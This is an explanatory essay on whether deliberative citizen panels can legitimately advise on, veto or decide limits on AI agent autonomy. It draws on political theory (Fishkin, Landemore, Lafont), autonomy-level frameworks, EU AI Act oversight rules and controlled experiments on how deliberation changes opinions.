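# Can deliberative citizen panels legitimately set limits on AI agent autonomy?

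## What deliberative panels are and what limiting an AI agent involves

A deliberative panel is a group of lay people, chosen to represent a larger population, who learn about a question, discuss it and then give a judgment. Governments have convened such panels on abortion, same-sex marriage, climate policy and town planning. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions for a user, such as buying, booking or sending messages. Companies now sell agents to the general public, so somebody has to decide each agent's autonomy level, which is how much it may do before a person must approve, check or take over. At present, the companies decide most of this.

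### How a citizens' assembly runs

A citizens' assembly usually brings together a few dozen to about 200 people, chosen by lottery (which political theorists call sortition), who meet over several days and write recommendations. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes the format, counts more than 600 so far, including smaller versions under names such as citizens' jury. *Citizens' assemblies*, by the British think tank Institute for Government, gives averages drawn from the OECD's records. A full assembly had 85 members and met for nine days over 17 weeks, while a jury had 46 members and met for five days. Assemblies cost about £758,000 on average and juries about £84,000, though not every organiser reported a figure.

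The process starts with a commissioner, usually a public authority, which pays for the assembly and receives its report. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* recommends that the commissioner publicly promise to respond to the assembly's recommendations or act on them. The commissioner then appoints a separate operator to run the assembly and make the final decisions about process. A ministry or company that chose the speakers and facilitators itself could steer members towards the answer it wanted, and outsiders would have little reason to believe that it hadn't.

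The panel's question should be neutral and in plain language. "Which purchases, if any, should an AI agent make without asking?" meets this standard, but "How can we stop AI agents from wasting people's money?" assumes that agents waste money. To find members, the operator often sends 10,000 to 30,000 invitations to people picked at random, then holds a second lottery among those who accept. The second lottery is stratified so that the panel matches the population on chosen traits such as age, sex and education. Meanwhile, a content group of experts and interested parties, who should hold differing views, prepares the briefing material.

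DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* describes a process in which members first agree on ground rules and criteria for judging proposals. They hear from experts and advocates, question them, and can ask for more speakers to fill gaps. Facilitators then lead small-group discussions where members develop options and weigh them against each other. Members draft their recommendations over several rounds. The commissioner may comment on the clarity of a draft, but members decide the final wording. They then vote on each recommendation separately, and those with at least 75 to 80 percent support go into the report, which members present to the commissioner in person. DemocracyNext sets a minimum of four full days for the process, and many national assemblies have run for 15 to 25 days.

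Citizens' assemblies are usually advisory, so their recommendations take effect only if someone else adopts them. A binding panel's decision would take effect under a rule that existed before the panel met. Ireland's system is between the two. According to the Institute for Government, a parliamentary committee there considers the recommendations and reports to the government, which may reject them but has to say why.

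### How a deliberative poll runs

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to correct a fault in conventional polls, which pick up impressions of headlines because most people have little reason to study a policy question closely. *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the method. Researchers survey a random sample, send the participants balanced briefing materials and invite them to spend a weekend together. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, and each group draws up questions for competing experts and politicians. Everybody then answers the original survey again. Fishkin and his long-time collaborator Luskin describe a European poll that added a questionnaire on arrival, which helps to separate changes of mind that happened at home, once people knew they were going, from those that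 happened during the event.

A deliberative poll produces a set of percentages. In a South Korean poll in 2011, the share in favour of continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 percent, and the share who thought the South should have nuclear weapons fell from 53 to 34 percent. The participants drafted no joint text. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab holds that such shifts represent what the public would conclude if it had the chance to learn about and discuss the issue. Whether that is true of the millions of people who did not take part depends on the sample, the briefing and the moderators.

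Assemblies and deliberative polls would give people writing rules for AI agents quite different material. An assembly can propose a rule that no expert had thought of, such as requiring an agent to ask before it accepts any contract that renews automatically. A deliberative poll can measure support for that rule only if the organisers put it in the questionnaire. However, the poll records the full spread of opinion, whereas an assembly with an 80 percent threshold would leave out a proposal that 70 percent of its members wanted. A poll also usually has several hundred participants, which makes its percentages less affected by chance.

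Organizations other than governments can also commission panels. In *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a deliberative poll on AI agents for autumn 2025, with the companies Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal taking part.

### What there is to limit

EU law does not define an AI agent. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission roughly defines one as a system that takes in information from its environment and, based on that information, takes actions that may affect that environment.

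A shopping agent told to replace a user's broken washing machine can be limited in several ways. Rules can restrict its tasks, so that it may compare and order machines but not open a store credit account. They can require it to wait for approval before it pays. They can cap what it spends or restrict what it can access, perhaps allowing it to use the shop's website and a saved card but not the user's inbox. They can also require a log of every step and a person to read it. Other limits include a way to stop the agent midway and a way to undo its actions, which is easy for an order that hasn't shipped and nearly impossible for a sent email. Finally, a rule can set whether the user, the shop or the company that built the agent bears the loss if the wrong machine arrives.

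Oversight requirements are rules that oblige someone to approve, monitor, log, stop or reverse an agent's actions. They depend on a person carrying them out, whereas caps and task lists can limit an agent even when nobody is monitoring it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from agency. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and it grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unattended has high autonomy and little agency. An agent that can browse the web, write code and edit files, but checks with the user as it goes, has more agency and less autonomy. People who worry about what agents might do can therefore remove tools or involve a person. Removing tools reduces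 what the agent can do for users, while involving a person takes up users' time.

Feng and colleagues' scale has five levels of autonomy, each named for the role left to the user. They illustrate it with a research request, but this section uses the washing machine as its example.

| Level and user's role | What happens | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user does the shopping. The agent suggests search terms, or sums up reviews on request. | Full control. The agent takes no step that the user has not called for or accepted. |
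| 2. Collaborator | The two split the work: the agent compares models while the user measures the space and checks delivery. | The user can edit the plan and take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and runs the search, and comes back with questions. Quiet or cheap? Is a week's wait all right? | The user can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over. |
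| 4. Approver | The agent picks the machine, the shop and the delivery date, then stops at the checkout. | The user says yes or no where the agent needs approval, and supplies missing passwords. |
| 5. Observer | The agent buys the machine and books the installation. The user can follow along in a log. | An emergency off-switch. |

The same model with the same tools could fit any of these rows. Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, and that developers can build a very capable agent that still asks before each step. If they are right, a panel can decide how much autonomy to allow a given model, whereas if autonomy simply rose with capability, it could only decide whether to allow the more capable models at all.

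Feng and colleagues list open problems with level 4, which looks like the natural compromise. A user who gets a stream of requests may stop reading them and approve everything. The agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and it may get that wrong. A rule such as "ask before anything important" leaves the agent to decide what is important. The "user" in this framework can also be another AI agent, so a level 4 agent might get all its approvals from software. Anyone who wants a human to approve the actions has to write that into the rule.

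*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts other scales by whether they measure the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five user roles and traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea remote operation. A scale based on user roles is attractive for a lay panel because most people know from work what it is to approve something or be consulted about it. But it leaves out everyone except the user, including the shop and the stranger who receives the agent's email.

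### Who sets the limits now

Developers set most of the limits on AI agents, as the consumer agents of late 2026 show. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes Dots as assistants that can notice a price drop on something the user bought and start a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI's Wallet feature also completes purchases only with the user's approval. Meta's Muse can keep comparing products after the user closes the app, but according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), each purchase needs its own approval, even when the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method.

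Both companies make the user an approver at the checkout and leave much of the searching to the agent, so an agent can have different autonomy levels for different tasks. Meta also uses software to supervise Muse. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes a separate agent called Sentinel that helps ensure Muse does nothing online without the user's approval.

A business that deploys an agent can add its own limits. For example, OpenAI enables Dots by default for its Enterprise customers, so it is up to the employer to object. Users can also set limits. Muse has separate permissions for connecting a shop, giving the agent access to an inbox and authorising a purchase, so a user can grant one and withhold the others.

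Experience with privacy notices suggests that settings may give people little protection. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) review research on website consent pop-ups and conclude that they leave users neither informed nor in control. The notices are long, full of legal jargon and so frequent that people grow numb to them. One person's consent also cannot cover data about other people. Kyi and colleagues propose that randomly selected "consent assemblies" decide on behalf of everyone affected. Their proposal concerns data collection and has not yet been put into practice, but AI agents raise the same problem, since an agent with access to one person's inbox also reads messages from people who never agreed to anything.

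The main legal provision in Europe is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of such a system (the company that develops it or puts it on the market under its own name) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months where they control them, and suspend use if they have reason to think that the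 system presents a risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not set a maximum level of autonomy. It mostly requires that people be able to intervene. It requires their approval in one case, remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

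None of these duties applies yet. The first of them should have started on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them a few days before. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety legislation. (Medical devices and machinery are the examples in the National Law Review.)

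An agent that buys washing machines appears to fall in neither group. The European Commission's guidance treats agents as ordinary AI systems, so the high-risk duties apply to an agent only when its purpose is high-risk. Draft guidelines, as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, would apply the same test to several agents that coordinate their actions. A person using an agent at home has no deployer's duties, because the amended Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal activity, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Other parts of the Act apply to consumer agents, including the ban on harmful manipulation and, since August 2026, transparency rules, but they do not settle which purchases or messages should require a person's approval. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

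### The question, stated exactly

The Collective Intelligence Project points out in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that companies are deploying agents while people debate how much leeway agents should have, and so are deciding the matter by default. A panel would be an alternative to that default or a check on it, depending on the panel's power. It might *advise* a developer or a legislature, which could reject the advice. It might *decide*, so that its limit took effect under a rule adopted beforehand. Or it might hold a *veto*, so that others would draft the limits but nobody could raise an autonomy level without the panel's consent.

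The limits differ as well. Some concern what an agent does, such as whether it should ask before it emails a stranger, while others concern how long a company should keep logs or who pays for a wrong order. The people affected also differ. They may be the customers of one product, the residents of one country, or everyone an agent deals with, including those who never chose to use one.

Legitimacy here means the right to make a decision that others have reason to accept even if they disagree with it. Whether a panel has that right could depend on its role, the limit in question and the people it acts for. Two hundred users of Muse might be well placed to advise Meta on its default settings but have no standing to bind a country. The question for the evidence is therefore whether a deliberative panel may advise on, decide or veto a particular limit on what AI agents do without human approval,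 and on whose behalf.

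## Political theory: what would give a panel the right to decide

Suppose a binding panel of 150 people votes 90 to 60 to let AI agents email strangers without the user's approval. A shopkeeper who was not on the panel and would have voted with the 60 starts to receive the emails. If the panel was legitimate, she has some reason to accept its decision anyway. Political theorists disagree about what that reason could be, and some doubt that choosing members by lottery can provide one.

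### The case for panels

Fishkin claims that his deliberative polls show what an informed public would think, which is also an argument for giving panels influence. In *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics* (2020), he gives an example from Japan. In 2011, the government was considering a switch from the state pension to individual funds that workers would invest for themselves. Nearly 70 percent of the public supported the switch in ordinary polls. In the deliberative poll, support fell from 69 percent to 29. Fishkin attributes the drop to people realizing that they would carry the investment risk themselves. The government eventually followed the same reasoning.

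A government has to decide something, so Fishkin asks which of the two majorities it should listen to. He compares the choice to a jury that votes once before the trial and once after it. Nobody would convict on the first vote, which supports his claim that a judgment formed after hearing evidence is the better guide. But a jury can convict because the law gives it that job, not because its verdict predicts what other citizens would have said, and the convicted person can appeal. Fishkin's argument therefore gives a government a good reason to consult a panel, but something else would have to give the panel power over the shopkeeper.

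Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, tries to justify a panel's authority to decide in *Open Democracy* (2020), which treats selection by lottery as a form of democratic representation in its own right. *The Oasis and the Mirage*, a review essay on this debate by Pénigaud de Mourgues, recounts her argument that random selection is more inclusive than election because the chance of serving does not depend on money, connections or social standing. She has also argued that a random group solves problems better because it brings more varied ways of thinking to them.

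The philosopher Alexander Guerrero goes furthest. His book *Lottocracy* (2024) proposes replacing elections with a lottery that chooses political officials from the entire adult citizenry, according to Boston Review's *Lottocracy*. The first half of the book diagnoses the failures of electoral democracy and the second half defends the alternative, according to Greene's review, *Lottocracy* (2026). Guerrero argues, for example, that parties stir up more disagreement than citizens would otherwise have. He thinks lotteries deserve power because elections do worse. This argument is awkward to apply to AI agents, because companies set most of the limits on agents today, and the faults of elected parliaments are no evidence about how a panel would compare with a company.

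### The blind deference objection

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, is the leading critic of binding panels, mainly through her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Like many supporters of panels, she starts from the premise that because laws coerce people, those who live under a law are owed reasons they could accept, even if the law is a good one.

In an earlier essay, *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), Lafont distinguishes two features people admire in panels. A panel is a *filter* because learning and discussion improve its members' opinions, and a *mirror* because its members resemble the population. She argues that neither feature gives a panel the right to decide, and that supporters cannot rely on both at once.

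If a panel's authority comes from turning raw opinion into considered opinion, it is hard to see why its members should be random lay people. Experts usually know more, and foreigners might add perspectives that no citizen has. Courts remove biased jurors without worrying about whether the rest still mirror the population. If considered opinion outranks raw opinion, it is also hard to justify elections in which millions of people vote without any deliberation.

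If a panel's authority rests on its resemblance to the public, it matters how its members are "like us". They are ordinary people, mostly without hidden agendas, and Lafont grants that this is a reason to trust their motives, but they may not share the shopkeeper's values. The 60 members in the minority heard the same experts as the 90 in the majority and reached the opposite conclusion, so she cannot infer that she would have joined the majority. She could read the panel's reasons and see whether she agrees, but then she would be trusting her own judgment, not the panel's. Lafont compares panels to advocacy groups. Someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty cannot also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite, and a representative panel includes people who would side with each.

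Deliberation also makes a panel less representative of the public, a point Lafont credits to John Parkinson (*Deliberating in the Real World*, 2006). By the end, members have become more like experts on the issue than like the citizens who did not take part. In the Japanese poll, the 29 percent support after deliberation no longer reflected public opinion, as the initial 69 percent had. Lafont considers it usurpation for a panel to then claim to speak for the people, and thinks this is hard to spot because the members did start out as a cross-section of the public.

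Lafont argues that binding panels require "blind deference" from everyone else. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she defines deference as *politically* blind when people have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made themselves, had they thought about it with the relevant information. A voter who picks candidates by tossing a coin defers in this way. Knowing little about an issue doesn't by itself make deference blind in Lafont's sense. Someone who has no idea how agents store passwords isn't deferring blindly when she follows the advice of a consumer group that shares her priorities.

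Lafont also thinks such shortcuts are fragile. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that a commission including ordinary citizens should oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians could not exploit public anger after a horrific crime. Lafont replies that this would inform the commission but leave everyone else as easy to inflame as before. In her view, Europe is safe from the return of the death penalty because most Europeans have made up their minds against it. For the same reason, a panel's permissive rule on AI agents might not survive the first widely reported case of an agent emptying someone's bank account.

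### How far the objection reaches

People constantly defer to others, usually with good reason. In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, Goodin (2020) describes a passenger who obeys the captain of a sinking ship and a patient who follows a doctor's orders. Both have judged for themselves that the other person is worth following, so Goodin doesn't consider their deference blind. He extends the argument to majority rule. Taylor and Rae proved that, under certain conditions, majority rule gets each person what she wants more often than any other rule does. A citizen who accepts the proof can defer to majorities for that reason.

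Lafont concedes this case because the citizen expects the decisions to match her own values, but not Goodin's other case, in which a citizen defers because majorities are likely to be correct. A correct decision could still go against everything that citizen cares about.

The concession seems to go further than Lafont allows. She holds that citizens have no more reason to think a panel's majority shares their values than to think its minority does. This is a mistake for a citizen who doesn't know how her values compare with other people's. If the panel is a good sample and splits 90 to 60, about 60 percent of the public would have sided with the majority after the same process, and the odds that she is one of them are 3 to 2. With the 75 percent threshold that some assemblies use, the odds are at least 3 to 1.

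But most people know something about how their situation compares with other people's. A disabled man who relies on an agent to write all his messages can guess that a rule requiring approval for each one will burden him more than the typical panel member. Lafont adds, in a note, that people care less about how often they get their way than about what is at stake when they don't. The odds of getting their way are therefore a decent reason for people to accept a panel's spending cap, but a poor reason to accept its decision about who may read private letters.

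Fishkin also replies that outsiders need not follow a panel blindly if the organisers publish the reasons for a change of opinion, as with investment risk in Japan. He adds that Lafont's favoured route, in which citizens challenge laws in court and so start a public debate, leaves nearly everybody out as well, since few people ever bring a case. Lee (2024) makes the same complaint in *Empowered Mini-Publics* ("mini-public" is the theorists' usual word for a deliberative panel). Lee argues that if a court's binding judgment can be legitimate because of the debate around it, so can a panel's. He also disputes Parkinson's point, arguing that people who learn about an issue in a reading group are still ordinary citizens, and that panel members soon go back to their jobs. Selection by lot does not rule out accountability either. In ancient Athens, officials chosen that way faced constant monitoring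 and had to account for their conduct when they left office.

Lafont replies that she opposes decisional power only when it bypasses citizens. A court gives the losing side specific reasons, which that side can later challenge to reopen the question. This narrows the disagreement a good deal, because a panel could in principle do the same if it published its reasons and some institution had to hear challenges to them.

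It is less certain that real panels can do this. Pénigaud de Mourgues observed two national assemblies in France and found that members often struggled to explain why they had changed their minds, and quickly forgot their reasons. Facilitators steered the deliberations and faced few checks. Members of the climate assembly came to distrust the general public even more than the government. They had first claimed a hearing as ordinary people, but by the end they based that claim on their competence, much as Parkinson's argument would lead us to expect. These are one observer's findings about two advisory assemblies, but they suggest that Lee's confidence that members stay close to the public is premature.

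### An equal chance and an equal say

In *The Lottocratic Mentality*, Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati (2025) attack the idea that a lottery treats citizens as political equals. They argue that a lottery equalises the chance of ruling over others. In a country of 50 million adults, a panel of 150 gives each adult one chance in about 333,000, and those who aren't selected have no share in the decision. In an election, voters all exercise power together by choosing between the programmes of competing parties, and their choice limits what the winners can do until the next election. Lafont and Urbinati call the outlook behind binding panels "technopopulism", because it combines the populist claim that a few people can embody the rest with the technocratic belief that politics is about finding correct solutions.

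Pénigaud de Mourgues thinks this criticism is unfair. He points out that no one says "you must obey me, because I am like you", and that a lottery-chosen body with no title to govern would have to justify itself to the public to keep its consent. He also denies that the mirror and the filter conflict, since elected parliaments are supposed to both reflect the range of opinion and pick out the best of it. Lafont and Urbinati also rely on both features in their own proposals for advisory panels, because they expect reasons that persuade a representative group to persuade other people.

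Members' own sense of their role does not settle whether they represent anyone. Lee cites Landemore's figure that 65 percent of members of a French assembly said they did not speak only for themselves. Pénigaud de Mourgues reports that a vast majority in the climate assembly said they represented either "myself" or "those who are like me", which he regards as essentially the same answer. The significance of these answers therefore depends largely on whether speaking for people like oneself counts as representing the public.

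The argument about equal power is strongest against Guerrero, who would take away the vote. It has less force against a panel that an elected parliament creates and can abolish, because voters still elect the parliament. Lafont argues that revocable consent is not enough, because citizens who hand all decisions to a dictator do not live in a democracy, even if they can later take the power back. She is right about the dictator, but a panel with power over one question for a year takes much less from other citizens, so the scope of a panel's power matters as much as the consent behind it.

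### Panels without the last word

Many of these objections disappear if the panel only advises, and Lafont describes several uses for such panels. When a panel's majority disagrees with public opinion, campaigners can cite the majority's view to make people reconsider. When the panel agrees with the public and the government does something else, officials can no longer say that the public would think differently if it understood the issue. Panels can also look ahead, the use best suited to AI agents. Most people have no opinion on a new technology such as gene editing, but a panel could learn enough to pick out the decisions that affect people's rights or welfare so much that everyone should hear about them.

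Fishkin worries that panels with no influence on decisions would go back to being "mere talk". Lee expects a binding panel would attract far more public attention, because people would know its decisions would have an effect.

One intermediate proposal is to pair a lottery-chosen chamber with an elected one. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), part of a blog series replying to Lafont's book, argues that the public would not be deferring blindly under this arrangement, because it could scrutinise any bill when it reached the elected chamber. Lafont and Urbinati would let citizens propose ballot measures, which a panel would select and amend before all citizens voted on them. The panel would have considerable power over what reached the ballot, but voters would make the final decision.

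In a referendum, voters who never hear the panel's reasons may vote on their first impressions, which is the problem panels were meant to solve, or they may simply follow the panel. Lafont imagines a measure that would have won 65 percent of the vote but gets 80 percent because uninterested voters copied the panel's recommendation, so opponents face more apparent support than the measure really has. A national vote is also a slow way to regulate products that change every few months. Fishkin's most ambitious remedy is Deliberation Day, a paid national holiday on which all voters would discuss the issues in small groups. If nearly everyone took part, few voters would have to defer to a panel. Fishkin now thinks that online discussion with automated moderators could make Deliberation Day affordable.

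Lafont makes one exception, saying that a binding panel may be acceptable if it shares power with an institution that for good reasons does not answer directly to voters, such as the judiciary. Such a panel might not make the system more democratic, but it need not make it less so. The exception extends naturally to regulators, but less obviously to companies, since she is discussing political institutions. Still, citizens have no vote on how much OpenAI or Meta lets its agent do unasked, so giving a panel some of that power would not take any away from citizens.

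### Does AI need democratic control at all?

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against broad public participation in AI governance. He thinks the case for it is weak because AI does not by itself create a need for the legitimacy that democratic procedures provide. He also argues that participation would duplicate existing institutions, use resources in ways that create new injustices, and bring its own moral blind spots. He would prefer to improve the democratic quality of the agencies that already make and carry out public decisions.

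His argument about legitimacy is persuasive for a setting that affects only the user, who can change it or switch to another product. It is weaker for the shopkeeper, who never chose the agent and cannot opt out of its emails. If a legislature turns the permission into law, state power is involved after all. A panel would not duplicate EU law, which sets no maximum autonomy level for shopping agents, though a regulator could fill that gap without a panel. The objection about resources applies much more to Deliberation Day than to a panel of 150 people who are paid for their time. The worry about blind spots is harder to answer, since a panel that spends six days on AI agents has no duty to consider what else the enforcement money could buy.

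In a *Scaling Laws* podcast interview, Landemore (2026) takes the opposite side, saying that officials, experts and companies should not be the only ones to decide AI's purpose and limits. Her position is partly compatible with Himmelreich's remedy, because an agency that wanted to become more democratic could convene a panel.

It is less clear whom the panel should be drawn from. A common answer is the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If an agent built in California and used by someone in Germany emails a hotel in Kenya, the developer, the user and the hotelkeeper are all affected. The next week, the same agent may write to people in 40 other countries. Nobody can list all these people in advance, so nobody can hold a lottery among them.

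The main alternative to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those who must obey the rule. Lafont thinks the all-affected principle is about justice, which requires fair rules for our dealings with everyone we cannot avoid affecting. She thinks the all-subjected principle is about democracy, which requires that the people bound by those rules have a say in making them. She also warns against using the all-affected principle to exclude people, because a law that violates human rights concerns everyone.

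On this view, a German panel could help make rules for agents used in Germany, provided that it took the hotelkeeper's interests seriously. It might hear evidence from people abroad who receive such messages, and recommend a complaints channel open to them. But if a panel of Americans chose a default setting that a company ships worldwide, users in Kenya would live with the result even though they had no chance of being selected and no parliament that could overrule the panel. A panel drawn from many countries would give them a chance of selection, but no world legislature exists to authorise it. For now, such a panel could advise a company, or decide on the company's behalf if the company let it, but could not claim to legislate for the world.

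### Five tests

These arguments yield five tests of whether a panel has the right to do what it proposes. None of them measures popularity. Surveys can measure whether outsiders accept a panel, but as Lafont says, perceived legitimacy cannot settle whether they have good reason to accept it.

*Authorisation* is necessary because being chosen by lottery does not give anyone the right to govern. A panel meets this condition if a body that controls the matter has publicly given it a defined task before it meets. *Fair selection* follows from the mirror argument. The people the decision would bind should have a known chance of being chosen, and the panel should match them on traits relevant to the question. For AI agents, these traits would include disability and whether people use agents.

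*Fair procedure* addresses the worry about facilitators and briefings. Opposing sides should approve the material, and outsiders should be able to inspect how the sessions ran. Fishkin's claim also suggests a direct check. If a panel shows what the public would think, a second random panel given the same question should reach roughly the same answer.

*Competence* means that members understand the options and the drawbacks of each. It has to be judged against the competence of whoever would otherwise decide, since Lafont is right that experts may do better on technical questions. *Accountability with a right to contest* comes from her main objection. The panel meets this standard if it publishes its reasons, including the minority's, and if people who reject those reasons have somewhere to challenge them.

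The more power a panel has, the stronger its justification must be. If a panel only advises, another body makes the final decision and can correct the panel's mistakes and answer to the public for them, which isn't the case when the panel's decisions are binding. A panel with a veto needs a level of justification between the two, because it can keep an autonomy level where it is but cannot impose a new one.

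| Test | To advise | To hold a veto | To decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | A company or public body asks for advice on something it controls. | A rule made beforehand lists the changes that the panel can block. | A law, or a company's binding commitment about its own product, hands over one question for a fixed period. |
| Fair selection | The operator reports who took part and which groups are missing. | People who would bear the risks of more autonomy can be selected, including non-users. | Everyone the rule binds has a roughly equal chance, and the panel still matches the population after refusals and dropouts. |
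| Fair procedure | Opposing sides check the briefing. | The company that wants the change has no part in running the panel. | Outsiders can inspect the full record, and a second panel reaches a similar result. |
| Competence | Members can explain the options and their costs. | Members can tell whether a proposed safeguard meets their concern. | The panel judges the question at least as well as the body it replaces. |
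| Accountability | The commissioner replies in public and answers for the outcome. | The panel gives reasons, and the company can return with a revised plan. | The panel gives reasons, courts can review the decision, and citizens can force a new one. |

Even a panel that met every condition in the last column would not have the final say on fundamental rights. Lafont holds that no majority, whether of a panel, a parliament or the whole electorate, can legitimately settle questions about those rights by numbers alone. If the shopkeeper could show that the emails, or an agent's access to her replies, violated her right to privacy, the vote of 90 to 60 would not be enough to override her claim.

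## Controlled experiments: how deliberation changes preferences

Fishkin's case for listening to panels assumes that deliberation causes members to change their minds, but opinions also shift for other reasons. If a panel on AI agents met in the same month that newspapers reported an agent emptying someone's savings account, its members would probably become more cautious even without deliberating. To separate the panel's effect from that of the news, researchers also survey a control group, whose members answer the same questions at about the same times but do not deliberate.

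### Measuring an effect

The effect of deliberation is the change among deliberators minus the change among controls:

effect = (deliberators after − deliberators before) − (controls after − controls before)

In an invented example, support for requiring agents to get approval before every purchase rises from 60 to 72 percent among deliberators and from 61 to 64 percent among controls. The estimated effect of deliberation is the 12-point rise among deliberators minus the 3-point rise among controls, or 9 points. The one-point gap between the groups at the start doesn't matter because the calculation compares changes.

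The formula assumes that both groups' views would have changed by the same amount without the panel. This is a safe assumption if researchers take people who have all agreed to attend and randomly choose the deliberators from among them. It is less safe if they invite one random group and leave another alone, because invited people can decline, and those who accept may be more curious or readier to change their minds than those who refuse.

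### America in One Room

The best-known experiment of this kind was a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 526 registered voters from across the United States discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares them with 844 controls. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the event.

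The analysis focuses on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each, at least 15 percent of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans the other, and most of the rest of each party leaned toward their own party's end. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. Views in the control group hardly changed.

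Members of the two parties also came to dislike each other less. On a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6, while among Democratic controls it fell from 21.8 to 21.1. Subtracting the controls' change gives an effect of 13.8 points. For Republicans' feelings about Democrats, the effect was 14.9 points.

The control group is especially useful for judging how people with extreme views changed. Someone who answers 10 in the first survey can only stay there or move down in the second, so inconsistent answering alone could look like moderation. Controls answer inconsistently too, so the researchers could adjust for this by accounting for the controls' movement. After that adjustment, deliberators who started at 0 or 10 still moved closer together on all 26 proposals.

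The parties sometimes moved closer without both moving towards the middle. Democratic opposition to taking fewer refugees grew from 58 to 75 percent, and the gap narrowed only because Republican support for it fell further, from 65 to 34 percent. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had not sharply divided them. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that partisans had never taken the other side's arguments seriously before they arrived. If so, a panel on AI agents might change many members' minds without bringing them closer together, unless they arrive with similarly one-sided views.

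The experiment's main weakness is self-selection among the participants. *America in One Room* (2022), an entry in Participedia's online catalogue of public participation exercises, reports that the organisers randomly divided a national sample into potential invitees and controls. Among the potential invitees, 2,741 completed the initial survey, but only 526 went to Dallas. Unlike the deliberators, the controls therefore include many people who would have refused the trip. The results are good evidence of how deliberation affects people who are willing to take part, but weaker evidence of how it would affect everyone else.

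### Why some groups become more extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is much more pessimistic about discussion. His "law of group polarization" holds that talking pushes a group further in the direction it already leans. For example, people mildly in favour of letting agents email strangers would end up strongly in favour. According to Fishkin and colleagues, Sunstein gives two causes. When most members lean one way, most of the arguments they hear favour that side. People also compare their views with those of the rest of the group and feel pressure to go along.

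Sunstein describes how a single group's views shift, whereas the Dallas results concern the distance between two parties, so both could be right. Testing his claim requires data on individual discussion groups. Researchers from the deliberative polling programme compiled such data from 21 polls in Britain, the United States, the EU, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The polls covered 372 small groups and 139 issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs.

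The researchers put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated three quantities. *Homogenisation* is the fall in a group's spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation. *Polarisation* is the movement of the group's average towards whichever end of the scale was nearer at the start. A group whose average goes from 0.6 to 0.7 scores +0.1, and one whose average goes from 0.6 to 0.5 scores −0.1. *Domination* is the movement of the group's average towards the initial average of its more advantaged members, meaning men, the better educated or the better off.

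| What happened to the group | Share of cases | Average size, on a scale of 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the kind of advantage | −0.015 to 0.008 |

Groups were slightly more likely to move away from the nearer extreme than towards it. The average participant's answer moved by a fifth of the scale, so this was not because people held on to their opinions. In a separate set of town hall meetings, where researchers seated people at tables at random, the pattern of persuasion did not fit Sunstein's law either.

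These figures can't rule out every kind of distortion. A slanted briefing would push men and women, or rich and poor, in the same direction, so it might not register as domination. The averages could also hide a few groups in which one loud member swayed the rest, although most of the scores are close to zero.

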